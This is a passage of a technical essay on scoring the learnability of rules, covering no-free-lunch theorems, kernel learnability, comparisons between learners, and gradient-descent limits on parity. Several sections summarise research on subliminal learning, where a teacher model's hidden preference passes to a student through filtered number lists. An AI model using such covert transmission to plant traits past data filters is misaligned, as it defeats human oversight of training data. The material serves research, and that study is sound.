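Probabilities must add up to 1, so a learner can lower one rule's score only by raising the scores of others. The average score over all sixteen rules is 4 bits with the uniform prior, which is the lowest average any prior can give. It is 4.19 bits with the prior that favours x1 and 4.46 bits with the one that favours XOR.

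The no-free-lunch theorems are a similar result about accuracy. In the 1990s, Schaffer and Wolpert proved the best-known version, which is that every learner is right on 50 percent of unseen inputs, averaged over all yes/no problems (summarised in Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*). For every rule that fits the training labels and answers yes on a given unseen input, another rule differs only by answering no there, so any prediction for that input is right under one rule and wrong under the other.

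Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik concede that these theorems make their unqualified thesis false, and restrict it to "sufficiently natural" spaces of meanings. The theorems concern averages, however, and would hold even if all learners ranked the rules identically, so the two biased priors are a more direct counterexample. The restricted thesis is hard to test until someone defines a natural space without reference to whether learners agree on it. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik call this their programme's central problem.

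Goldblum and colleagues reply to the theorems that an average over all rules is mostly an average over noise. They prove a version that makes this explicit. Take n inputs with random labels from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average loss on them of at least

$$\ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{n}\Big(K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + c\Big)$$

K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language. The classifier can beat guessing only by containing about as many bits as it saves. On 10,000 random yes/no labels, a classifier with a 1,000-bit program can save at most about 0.1 bits per label, ignoring the small terms.

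Goldblum and colleagues, however, used compressed versions of trained networks to encode the real labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and several tabular datasets. In most cases the total encoding was far smaller than a plain list of the labels.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether networks' preferences are specific to one kind of data. They arranged tables about airline delays, clicks and other subjects as images and trained convolutional networks on them, even though these networks are designed for photographs and the tables have no spatial structure. They could still compress the trained networks enough to derive guarantees that account for most of the networks' accuracy on new data. Language models with random weights also preferred number sequences with short expressions, so training on text can't be the only source of that preference.

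These experiments are good evidence that quite different networks are biased toward orderly data over noise. They don't show that the networks would rank two orderly rules the same way, which a complexity score requires.

The theorems also allow a strong preference of this kind. With seven yes/no inputs there are 128 parity rules, one for each set of inputs whose yeses we count. A Bayesian learner that spreads half its prior evenly over them gives each a score of 8 bits instead of 128. The scores of the other rules rise by only 1 bit, to 129.

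### A fixed supply of learnability

The trade-off is much tighter for kernel regression, a method that predicts from the similarity between inputs. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, show that such a learner has a fixed total to distribute among functions. A kernel K(x, x′) is a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. With n training inputs S and their answers y, the prediction for a new input x is

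$$\hat f(x) = \mathbf{k}_{xS}\,\mathbf{K}_{SS}^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}$$

where k_xS contains the similarities between x and the training inputs, and K_SS contains those among the training inputs themselves. This is the version without a ridge term, which would shrink the predictions towards zero.

Let ⟨f, g⟩ be the average of f(x)g(x) over the input distribution. For a function with ⟨f, f⟩ = 1, such as any rule with answers +1 and −1, Simon and colleagues define learnability as

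$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_S\,\langle f, \hat f\rangle$$

It is 0 before any training and 1 when the prediction always equals the target.

Now take a complete set of orthogonal functions. "Complete" means that every function on the inputs is a weighted sum of functions in the set, and "orthogonal" means that ⟨f, g⟩ = 0 for any two of them. For two inputs with values +1 and −1, the constant 1, x1, x2 and the product x1x2 form such a set. The product is XOR, up to a swap of the answers. For any complete set, the conservation law is

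$$\sum_f \mathcal{L}(f) = n$$

To prove it, note that the prediction depends linearly on the training answers. If we write target and prediction as weighted sums of the functions in the set, a matrix T turns the target's weights into the prediction's weights. The learnability of each function for a given training set is the matching entry on T's diagonal, so the total is the trace of T. Rearranging the product inside the trace gives

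$$\mathrm{Tr}(T) = \mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathbf{K}_{SS}\mathbf{K}_{SS}^{-1}\big) = n$$

This holds for every training set, and so on average. With a ridge term, the total is less than n.

For example, take the kernel

$$K(x,x') = 5 + 2x_1x_1' + 2x_2x_2' + x_1x_2x_1'x_2'$$

Every input has a similarity of 10 to itself. After one training example, the learnabilities are the kernel's weights divided by 10: 0.5 for the constant, 0.2 each for x1 and x2, and 0.1 for XOR. If we raise the weight of XOR from 1 to 11, the learnabilities become 0.25, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.55. XOR is now the easiest of the four to learn, the other three are harder than before, and the learnabilities still sum to 1.

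If the complete set has M functions, their average learnability is n/M for every kernel. A learner that memorised the n answers and predicted 0 everywhere else would have the same average. A kernel can therefore do better than memorisation on some of these functions only by doing worse on others, and its weights determine which functions it does better on. The expected squared error on f is at least (1 − 𝓛(f))², so low learnability means a large error.

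Simon and colleagues describe the law as a stronger version of Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem. With seven yes/no inputs, their law averages over 128 functions, whereas Wolpert's theorem averages over all 2^128 possible functions.

They use the law to show why parity is hard for kernels that are unaffected by rotations of the inputs, including the kernel of a very wide, fully connected network. If the number of inputs d is odd, parity over all of them is the least learnable of 2^(d−1) parity functions. With n examples, the learnabilities of these functions sum to at most n, so the learnability of parity over all the inputs is at most n/2^(d−1). With 21 inputs, such a kernel needs at least 524,288 examples to reach an error of 0.25. A learner that solves linear equations would need slightly more than 21 examples.

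For common kernels, it is becoming possible to write down which functions the learner favours. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues) forecasts learning curves on real image datasets from the covariance of the data and a breakdown of the target function into polynomials. The functions these kernels favour resemble Hermite polynomials applied to the data. The hidden description language therefore depends on the input distribution as well as on the kernel.

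### Networks that learn their own features

The law applies to very wide networks because training them can be equivalent to kernel regression with a fixed kernel. Simon and colleagues checked this on ten points around a circle, using each of ten orthogonal functions in turn as the target. The learnabilities added up to n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks with various depths and activation functions, though with only one run per function. In another experiment, on rules with eight yes/no inputs, the theory's predictions remained informative for networks with layers as narrow as 50 units. Higher learning rates tended to make the match worse.

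The proof requires the matrix T to be the same for every target. A network that learns features breaks this condition, because the labels change which inputs it treats as similar. Each target then has its own T, and the total need not be n. For example, the equation-solving learner can almost always identify any of the 128 parity functions on seven bits from 20 random examples. These functions form a complete set, so its total learnability is close to 128, while a kernel's would be 20.

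In the experiments by Simon and colleagues, functions with a lower frequency, which for these rules means parities over fewer inputs, were easier to learn at every width tested. The experiments don't show how far ordinary networks depart from the law when they learn features. The limit on code lengths still applies to such networks, because it depends only on probabilities adding up to 1. But it is far looser for them, since favouring all the parity rules takes just 1 bit.

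### Making the choice explicit

Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, include the choice of language in the definition of complexity. They start from the best two-part description of a dataset's labels,

$$C = \min_p \Big[\sum_i -\log p(y_i \mid x_i) + K(p)\Big]$$

The sum is the loss of a classifier p on the labels, and K(p) is again its Kolmogorov complexity. To apply this to neural networks, they replace K(p) with a KL divergence between two distributions over the weights w:

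$$C_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\Big[\sum_i -\log p_w(y_i \mid x_i)\Big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

P is a distribution chosen before any data, and Q is one chosen after training. Q can be broad for weights whose exact values don't matter, so those weights take few bits to describe. The number β sets how much complexity counts relative to loss.

Achille and colleagues call P and Q "two arbitrary choices", and different choices give different classical measures. If P gives exponentially less probability to weights with higher Kolmogorov complexity, and Q is a single setting of the weights, the KL divergence equals the Kolmogorov complexity of those weights, up to a constant. If P is the average result of training on many possible datasets, the expected divergence is the mutual information between weights and data. If P is a very wide Gaussian and Q is also a Gaussian, the divergence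 depends mainly on the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change.

The calculation for the sixteen rules is a special case. Suppose each setting of the weights computes one rule with certainty, and let Q be P restricted to the settings that compute f. The loss is then zero, and the KL divergence is −log of the total probability of those settings under P. For β = 1, this is the lowest possible value of C_β, and it equals the Bayesian code length of f under the prior over rules that P induces.

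Achille and colleagues trained an image network to minimise C_β at different values of β, which sets how heavily complexity is penalised. The network could fit MNIST even at a high β, but could fit CIFAR-100 only at a much lower one. Random labels required the lowest β, and the threshold was about the same for 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 images. In theory, that threshold is β = 1 when P is based on Kolmogorov complexity, but the experiment used a Gaussian P and the threshold was different. The datasets ranked as one would expect, but the thresholds depend on P.

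C_β also leaves out how hard it is for training to reach a good solution. Achille and colleagues cite earlier work on networks that were trained first on slightly blurred images and then couldn't be fine-tuned on the sharp versions, although the two tasks are almost the same. A prequential code length includes this difficulty, so the distribution Q(f) that a network defines depends on both what its training algorithm can find and which rules its weights can express briefly.

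## Do different learners find the same rules hard?

A learner's inductive bias acts as a description language, so a learnability score can describe a rule itself only if different learners rank rules by difficulty in about the same order. In their "ease-of-learning invariance thesis", Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik conjecture that all sufficiently general learners share a single order of meanings from easy to hard, up to the learning counterpart of a constant, and that the patterns common to human languages follow this order. They concede that the thesis is false for arbitrary sets of rules and limit it to "sufficiently natural" ones.

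It isn't clear what would refute the restricted thesis. Suppose one learner needs fewer examples for rule f than for rule g, another needs fewer for g, and repeated training confirms both results. A defender can reply that one of the learners isn't general enough, that the rules aren't natural, or that the difference is within the constant. To rule out these replies, researchers would have to choose the set of rules before any training (for example, the quantifiers for which some language has a word), use only learners that eventually learn every rule in the set, and specify how large a reversal has to be. A reliable reversal of that size would then refute the thesis. A positive correlation between two learners is much weaker evidence for the thesis, because many pairs of rules can still be reversed when the correlation is 0.6.

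### A shared order for photographs

The best-known evidence for a shared order concerns single photographs, not rules. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, 22 of AlexNet and 6 of DenseNet on ImageNet. All three are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each copy started from its own random weights. At many points during training, they recorded which images each copy classified correctly, and they averaged the results into an "accessibility" score for each image:

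$$\text{accessibility}(x) = \frac{1}{E N}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f_i^{e}(x) = y\big]$$

Here f_i^e is copy i at the e-th of E points in training, N is the number of copies, and y is the correct label. An image scores close to 1 if nearly every copy learns it early.

Accessibility scores from two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50 copies had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, even though AlexNet got 45 percent of images wrong and ResNet-50 only 24 percent. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could classify, then learned others. Within an architecture, this agreement held when the optimiser, learning rate, width, depth and initialisation were changed. Networks that trained on separate parts of a dataset also learned a common set of test images in almost the same order.

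The order in which neural networks learn images seems to depend on the networks as well as on the data. If it came from the data alone, perhaps because any sensible method learns typical images before odd ones, other methods should learn in a similar order. Hacohen and colleagues tested this with AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding simple ones one at a time. On CIFAR-10, its order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of a small convolutional network. When AdaBoost received features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels, it became much more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05.

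Agreement on the order of learning also disappears on some artificial data. Hacohen and colleagues built a dataset of striped patches in twelve overlapping classes, which differed in colour and stripe angle. They also used points from two largely overlapping bell-shaped distributions, and photographs of small mammals with random labels. On all of these, even networks with the same architecture learned the examples in different orders from one run to the next, so the variation isn't due to differences between architectures. They found no real dataset on which this happened.

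But the thesis concerns the order of rules, and a shared order of examples doesn't imply a shared order of rules. Two learners could both learn ordinary cats before unusual ones even if only one of them finds telling cats from dogs easier than parity. Hacohen and colleagues also stress that how easy an example is depends on its context as well as the example itself.

### Strings that divide the architectures

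Formal languages allow a direct comparison of rules. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a transformer on 18 languages. They gave every network five layers and about 64,000 weights, and trained it on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols. The test strings had up to 500 symbols, so a network had to find a rule that also works on much longer strings. These are some of the average accuracies over ten runs:

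| A string belongs if | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its first symbol is 1 | 98% | 80% | 94% |
| Its first and last symbols match | 99% | 60% | 83% |
| It has an odd number of 1s | 56% | 71% | 90% |
| It is a correct sum in arithmetic modulo 5 | 69% | 100% | 98% |
| It repeats 01 any number of times | 72% | 97% | 97% |
| It is a string, a marker and the same string again | 63% | 76% | 69% |

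Whether the rule about matching ends is harder than the rule about arithmetic depends on the network. Matching ends is easier for the transformer by 30 percentage points, but arithmetic is easier for the simple recurrent network by 40 points and for the LSTM by 15. Based on the spread between runs, these gaps are about nine, six and two standard errors respectively, so chance is unlikely to explain them, except perhaps for the LSTM.

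The difference may come from how each architecture processes a string. A transformer can look up the first symbol directly in a string of any length, whereas a recurrent network has to keep it in memory while it reads the rest. The arithmetic task has no operator precedence, so a recurrent network can solve it by updating a running total. Butoi and colleagues also point to sensitivity, the tendency of the answer to change when one symbol changes. Transformers do badly on highly sensitive rules like parity and well on rules that depend on only one or two symbols.

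The table compares the three orders across all 18 languages. For each pair of architectures, it gives the rank correlation and the number of clear reversals among the 153 pairs of languages. A reversal is clear if one architecture is at least ten percentage points more accurate on the first language of a pair and the other architecture is at least ten points more accurate on the second.

| Architectures | Rank correlation | Clear reversals |
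|---|---|---|
| Transformer and simple recurrent network | 0.36 | 20 |
| Transformer and LSTM | 0.63 | 4 |
| Simple recurrent network and LSTM | 0.54 | 5 |

By this measure, the two recurrent architectures are no more alike than the LSTM and the transformer. Fifteen of the 20 reversals in the top row involve the rule about matching ends, and without that rule the correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.61. Two learners can therefore have a low correlation because they differ strongly on one rule, which is a reason to list the reversed pairs next to the coefficient.

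Some of these differences also depend on how training is set up. In a second experiment, Butoi and colleagues used strings of up to 80 symbols to help decide when to stop training, and they reported the best of 40 runs. The simple recurrent network then reached 100 percent on matching ends, so it can learn that rule. The transformer still reached only 60 percent on parity and 88 percent on arithmetic, while both recurrent networks reached 100 percent on each.

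Which networks find a rule hard also depends on the form of the task. In a 2023 study by Delétang and colleagues, networks wrote out the answer instead of accepting or rejecting a string. The transformer struggled with the rule about matching ends and the recurrent networks did very well, the opposite of what Butoi and colleagues found.

A defender of the thesis could say that accuracy on strings more than ten times as long as the training strings measures extrapolation. Learners might agree more about how fast they learn on strings of ordinary length. The objection that strings of zeros and ones aren't a natural space of meanings is weaker, because parity is close to the quantifier "an even number of", which Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik use as an example.

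### Six ways to sort eight objects

Psychologists have a much older test of this kind. Three yes/no properties distinguish eight objects, and there are 70 ways to pick four of the objects as members of a category. These reduce to six types if we treat the three properties as interchangeable, and do the same for "yes" and "no" and for the two groups of objects. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a study of how hard people found each type to learn.

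The table lists one rule of each type for properties p, q and r. The third column shows how many times properties appear in the rule's shortest formula made of AND, OR and NOT. For example, "exactly one of p and q" becomes "(p and not q) or (q and not p)", where properties appear four times. The last column is Franco's measure, the share of single-property changes that reverse the answer.

| Type | Rule | Mentions | Franco's measure |
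|---|---|---|---|
| I | p | 1 | 0.33 |
| II | Exactly one of p and q | 4 | 0.67 |
| III | q if p is present, otherwise r | 4 | 0.50 |
| IV | At least two of p, q and r | 5 | 0.50 |
| V | p, but reversed when q and r are both present | 6 | 0.67 |
| VI | An odd number of p, q and r | 10 | 1.00 |

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins found that type I was easiest for people to learn, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. The formula lengths are compatible with this order, but Franco's measure puts type II after types III and IV. Since training time for Franco's networks rose with the measure, we should expect type II to be relatively harder for networks like these than for people.

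Type IV shows why people and networks might differ. Each property alone predicts the answer for six of the eight objects, so a network that gradually adjusts its weights makes progress from the start. In type II, no single property helps predict the answer, but people can notice that r is irrelevant and then need to remember only four combinations of p and q. Ordinary networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn type IV before type II. In 1992, John Kruschke reproduced the human order with ALCOVE, a network that also learns an attention strength for each property.

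The order of difficulty isn't fixed for people either. In 2013, Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues reported that people's advantage on type II over type IV depends on the instructions and largely disappears when nothing encourages them to look for a rule. So type II is a poor test of whether networks resemble people in general, but it shows that a learner's search strategy can change how hard a rule is relative to others.

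### Adults learning "gleeb"

*Adult learning of a novel quantifier tracks semantic universals* (Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik, 2026) lets us compare people with the LSTMs that learned quantifiers in 2019. The researchers taught 372 English-speaking adults a made-up word, "gleeb". They gave each participant one of eight meanings to learn, with between 44 and 50 people per meaning. In each trial, participants saw a sentence like "Gleeb of the squares are red" above a row of coloured shapes and judged whether it was true. Participants completed 84 trials with feedback, then 12 without.

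For the upward monotone "at least 3", adults were right in 81 percent of the test trials. They did worse on "between 3 and 6" (67 percent) and on "an even number" (58 percent). Upward monotone quantifiers were also easier for the networks. Other comparisons are mixed:

| Comparison | LSTMs | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| "At least 3" and "the first 3" | "At least 3" faster | 81% and 70% |
| "The first 3" and "the last 3" | "The first 3" faster | 70% and 70% |
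| "Not all" and "not only" | No clear difference | 67% and 53% |

LSTMs and adults also differed on downward monotone quantifiers. The LSTMs learned "at most 3" much faster than a non-monotone quantifier, but adults scored 67 percent on both "at most 2" and the non-monotone "between 3 and 6".

"At most 2" is true exactly when "at least 3" is false. Swapping true and false shouldn't make a quantifier harder for a network, but the adults' accuracy on these two differed by 14 points. Ramotowska and colleagues suggest that some of this gap comes from applying the meaning rather than learning it. When none of the shapes had the colour named in the sentence, accuracy fell to 50 percent for "at most 2" and "an even number", which are both true in that case, but was 87 percent for the other two numerical quantifiers, which are false.

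The adults also already knew a language. When asked what "gleeb" meant, many gave familiar words such as "most", "some" or "all", and Ramotowska and colleagues think that most participants were matching the new word to meanings they already knew. After the researchers controlled for this kind of strategy, "at least 3" still had an advantage over "an even number", but its advantage over "the first 3" and "the last 3" was no longer significant. Only two of the 46 people who had to learn "not only" performed reliably above chance, perhaps because "only of the squares" isn't grammatical English.

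Large language models can learn a rule from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024), Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld found that models did this less well as the logical complexity of the concept rose. Learning from a prompt is very different from training a small LSTM, so the similar trend is encouraging for the thesis. However, language models train on human text, so they aren't an independent check on the human order of difficulty.

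### Starting weights and a love of cats

The order of difficulty can differ even between two learners with the same architecture. In the seven-input networks of Mingard and colleagues, a wider spread of initial weights made simple rules much harder. The width of a student also changes how closely it agrees with a teacher. Pretraining can have a larger effect, because it can determine whether a student picks up a behaviour at all.

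In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model, the teacher, to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers. Then they trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. The student often acquired the preference and named the cat as its favourite animal. They reported that the preference didn't transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models.

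A little algebra shows why the same starting weights could matter, at least for a teacher that is itself a slightly changed version of the student. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ is small. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on the training inputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step of gradient descent on the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

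$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta$$

The direction of this change compares with the direction of the teacher as follows:

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are about. Training on numbers can move the student's weights towards the teacher's, and so make its answers about cats more like the teacher's. If the student starts from unrelated weights, Δ is large and the approximation fails.

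Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues give a clear example in *Beyond Owls* (2026). They trained students on a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, after the teacher had learned to count letters. A student with the same base model as the teacher improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points in one setup and 32.5 in another. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, did not learn the skill from the teacher's answers. Its accuracy was 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for a control student. Nemotron was able to learn the skill, however, and reached 80.9 percent when they trained it directly on letter counting.

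Subliminal learning doesn't contradict the definition of a learnability score, because the definition draws training and test inputs from the same distribution, while in subliminal learning the student trains on number lists and is tested with questions about animals. But if we want to score a teacher's whole behaviour and the training inputs cover only part of it, the score on the rest can depend heavily on what the student shares with the teacher.

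### How much has to be shared?

Later work has softened the claim that subliminal learning requires the same starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small Pythia language models with 160 million weights. They varied the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data to separate the effects of the two. They measured transfer as the probability that a student gives to the teacher's favourite animal, minus the probability given by a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The last column below covers only runs that beat every control, so it overstates the typical gain.

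| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer remains in every row, and Tang and colleagues found that chance couldn't explain it. Sharing the initial weights helps, but most of the effect goes away if the order of the data changes, so the starting weights in the algebra have to be the weights after pretraining. In OLMo, another family of models, sharing only the initial weights was no better than sharing only the pretraining text. The median gains were 2.1 points for shared initial weights, 3.4 for shared text, and 9.6 for the same model.

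Tang and colleagues also tried training in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word. Preferences again passed between different models, but this time students that were the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. How much a student's starting weights matter therefore depends partly on how much information the teacher's answers contain.

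One of their results is close to what the invariance thesis would need. They took 13 checkpoints from the pretraining of a model and trained a student from each checkpoint on numbers from a teacher at each of the others, as well as its own. The amount of transfer was roughly

$$T_{ij} \approx a_i\, b_j$$

with one factor for the teacher's checkpoint, another for the student's, and a correction for checkpoints close together. If that were exactly true, and all the student factors were positive, every student would rank the teachers in the same order. The model explained 90 to 97 percent of the variation in held-out pairs across 13 such grids of Pythia models. However, all the learners in each grid came from one pretraining run, and a checkpoint's strength as a teacher or student could also vary with the trait. Between different models, transfer was often much stronger in one direction than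 in the other.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026) offer an explanation for the weak transfer between models. They treat a preference as a direction in a model's internal activity, and find that adding a direction taken from one model helps predict that model's numbers, but less reliably for another model. On this account, a student learns the number lists more easily if the same direction already connects cats with those numbers in that student.

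### The training recipe

The same literature shows how easily an effect of the settings can be mistaken for a property of the behaviour. Many of these students are trained with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds to each one a learned product of two thin matrices. The rank of this product limits the number of directions in which the weights can change.

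*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared ranks and found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ones and vanished when all the weights were trained. It concluded that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, but it used the same learning rate at every rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and then tuned the learning rate for each rank separately. The peak disappeared, and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights were all trained.

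With more data (500,000 different lists), students of every rank acquired the preference strongly, including the one that trained all its weights. Tests with little data would therefore suggest that most of these learners can't acquire the behaviour, even though they differ little when given more.

Feng and colleagues also found that the effect of the optimiser depends on the data. After 4,500 training steps, plain gradient descent on random batches transferred the preference if the student saw 100,000 different lists, but not if the student saw 10,000 lists thirty times each. AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, succeeded with the repeated lists. These are best-case results, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate at which the student showed the preference most strongly.

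The wording of the test prompts can affect the measured result as much as the training does. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with the model's default instruction in every prompt. At rank 32, the students mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when the test prompts included that instruction and in 12.9 percent when they didn't, compared with 8.9 percent before training. A student can therefore seem to have hardly learned a behaviour when it has learned it but shows it mainly in a particular context.

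### Scoring with a panel

Since how rules rank in difficulty depends on the learner, a single learner's score shouldn't be treated as the complexity of a rule. It is better to score each behaviour with several learners that differ in architecture, initial weights and, if they have any, pretraining. Each learner should have its own tuned learning rate, because a shared one can favour some of them, as it did with the adapters. The scores should also cover more than one training-set size, in case the ranking changes with more data.

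Several runs of each learner are necessary to tell a disagreement from noise. If r_AB is the correlation between the orders of learners A and B, and r_AA and r_BB are the correlations between repeated runs of each, a standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}}$$

If two learners' scores have a correlation of 0.54 with each other, and each learner's scores have a correlation of 0.8 across its own repeated runs, the correlation corrected for noise is about 0.68. In the experiments of Hacohen and colleagues, the correlation between groups of ResNet-50 copies was 0.99, so noise in ResNet-50's scores can hardly explain why its correlation with AlexNet was lower, at 0.87.

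A correlation also depends on which rules are in the set. If we add a few rules that every learner finds trivial and a few that none can learn, the coefficient goes up, even though the learners still disagree about the rules in between. So a report should name the pairs of rules that different learners rank in opposite orders, and give the size of the difference for each learner.

If one rule is easier than another for every network in the panel, it is reasonable to call that rule simpler. In the results of Butoi and colleagues, the order is the same for the transformer, the simple recurrent network and the LSTM on 77 of the 153 pairs of languages. Three unrelated orders would agree on about 38. For example, repeating 01 is easier than copying a string for all three networks. The order differs between networks for the other half of the pairs, including the pair of matching ends and arithmetic.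 Leaving those pairs unranked would be more accurate than averaging the three scores.

Agreement between learners means less when the learners are similar. ResNet-50 and DenseNet would agree almost perfectly about which photographs are hard, but both are convolutional networks, and adding AdaBoost to the panel would remove much of the agreement. A panel should therefore include learners different enough that they might disagree, as long as each can learn the rules in question.

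## Which behaviours does the score misjudge?

The score overrates the complexity of rules that take one line to write down but that gradient descent can hardly learn. A panel of different learners can't correct for this if they all learn by some form of gradient descent, as nearly all neural networks do. The score also depends on which inputs the student sees, so it can miss parts of a behaviour entirely.

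### Parity over a hidden set of bits

A parity rule counts the 1s at a secret set of positions in a d-bit input and answers "odd" or "even". We can state the rule in just d bits by specifying which positions count.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset of d input bits. Each network had a hidden layer of 10d units, enough to represent any such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

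Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for simultaneous equations, solves the same problem easily. Let v_i be 1 if position i counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then an equation in which only odd and even matter. Suppose there are three bits and the answer is "odd" for the inputs 110, 011 and 100. The last example gives v_1 = 1. The first makes v_1 + v_2 odd, so v_2 = 0, and the second then gives v_3 = 1. With 30 bits, 40 random examples are enough to determine the positions with probability above 99.9 percent.

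Gradient descent doesn't solve equations. It adjusts the weights using averages over examples. Let p_w(x) be the output of a network with weights w, and let h(x) be the correct answer, written as +1 or −1. For half the squared error, the gradient over the whole input distribution is

$$\nabla F_h(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[p_w(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\big]$$

Only the last term depends on the rule, and it measures how strongly h correlates with the network's derivatives. On uniformly random inputs, any two different parities are uncorrelated, and no function can correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated functions. Its squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most its own mean square. If G² is the mean squared length of ∇p_w(x), the squared length of the last term, averaged over all parities, is therefore at most

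$$\frac{G^2}{2^d}$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a bound of this size for several losses and for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network wouldn't help. With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden positions has a typical length of at most G/32,768. The sampling error in an average over n examples is about G/√n, so at any given setting of the weights it takes roughly a billion examples to distinguish that part from the error.

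A statistical-query learner is one that receives only approximate averages. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, credits Michael Kearns with proving that no efficient learner of this kind can learn parities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the intuition that if the averages are accurate to within τ, one query can test for only about 1/τ² parities. At τ = 0.01, each query can test for about 10,000 of the billion parities on 30 bits, so a learner would need roughly 100,000 queries.

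None of this quite proves that training a network must fail. The gradient on a single example contains information about that input and its label, but averaging over many examples removes most of it. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from single-example gradients, and suggests that even gradient descent could learn it from carefully chosen initial weights. The bound also assumes that the positions are random, so it doesn't cover a single rule fixed in advance, such as parity over all the bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable LSTM can learn that rule.

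*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) found that a variety of networks can also learn parities over a few positions, taking about n^O(k) steps for k of n bits on small problems. Accuracy jumps abruptly after a long stretch in which neither loss nor error improves, although the paper's analysis shows that training is gradually strengthening the right solution. If we stop before the jump, the learning curve looks the same as it does for coin tosses.

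For example, there are 19,600 ways to choose 3 positions out of 50. A learner that checks every choice needs only about 21 examples to find the right one with 99 percent confidence. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites lower bounds for statistical-query learners that come to about 125,000 queries, or 2,500 examples, ignoring constant factors.

A student trained by gradient descent might fail to learn what its teacher learned by gradient descent if the teacher had more help. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks several images, each of a line sloping up or down, and trained them to compute a parity over the slopes. Networks that also trained on the slope of each line learned much faster than networks that trained only on the final answer. With more images, the networks trained only on the final answer made no progress. A student that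 trains only on the final answers of a teacher trained with intermediate ones could fail in the same way.

### Rules that look like noise

Parity is hard to learn by gradient descent but easy for an algorithm that solves equations, whereas a pseudorandom function is hard for every efficient algorithm to learn. It belongs to a family of functions that are quick to compute, one for each secret key. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the function from a table filled in by coin tosses, even if the tester chooses the inputs. Servedio explains that this rules out learning because nobody can predict coin tosses, so a student that predicted the function's answers could be used to tell the two apart. Cryptographers believe pseudorandom functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

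If a teacher's weights contained such a key, a short program could compute the teacher's rule, but an efficient student would match the teacher's yes/no answers only about half the time.

Finzi and colleagues prove a related result for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a random key of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. It uses epiplexity S, the length of the program in the best two-part description that runs within a time limit, and time-bounded entropy H, the expected number of bits that the data takes under that program. If the limit is polynomial time, then

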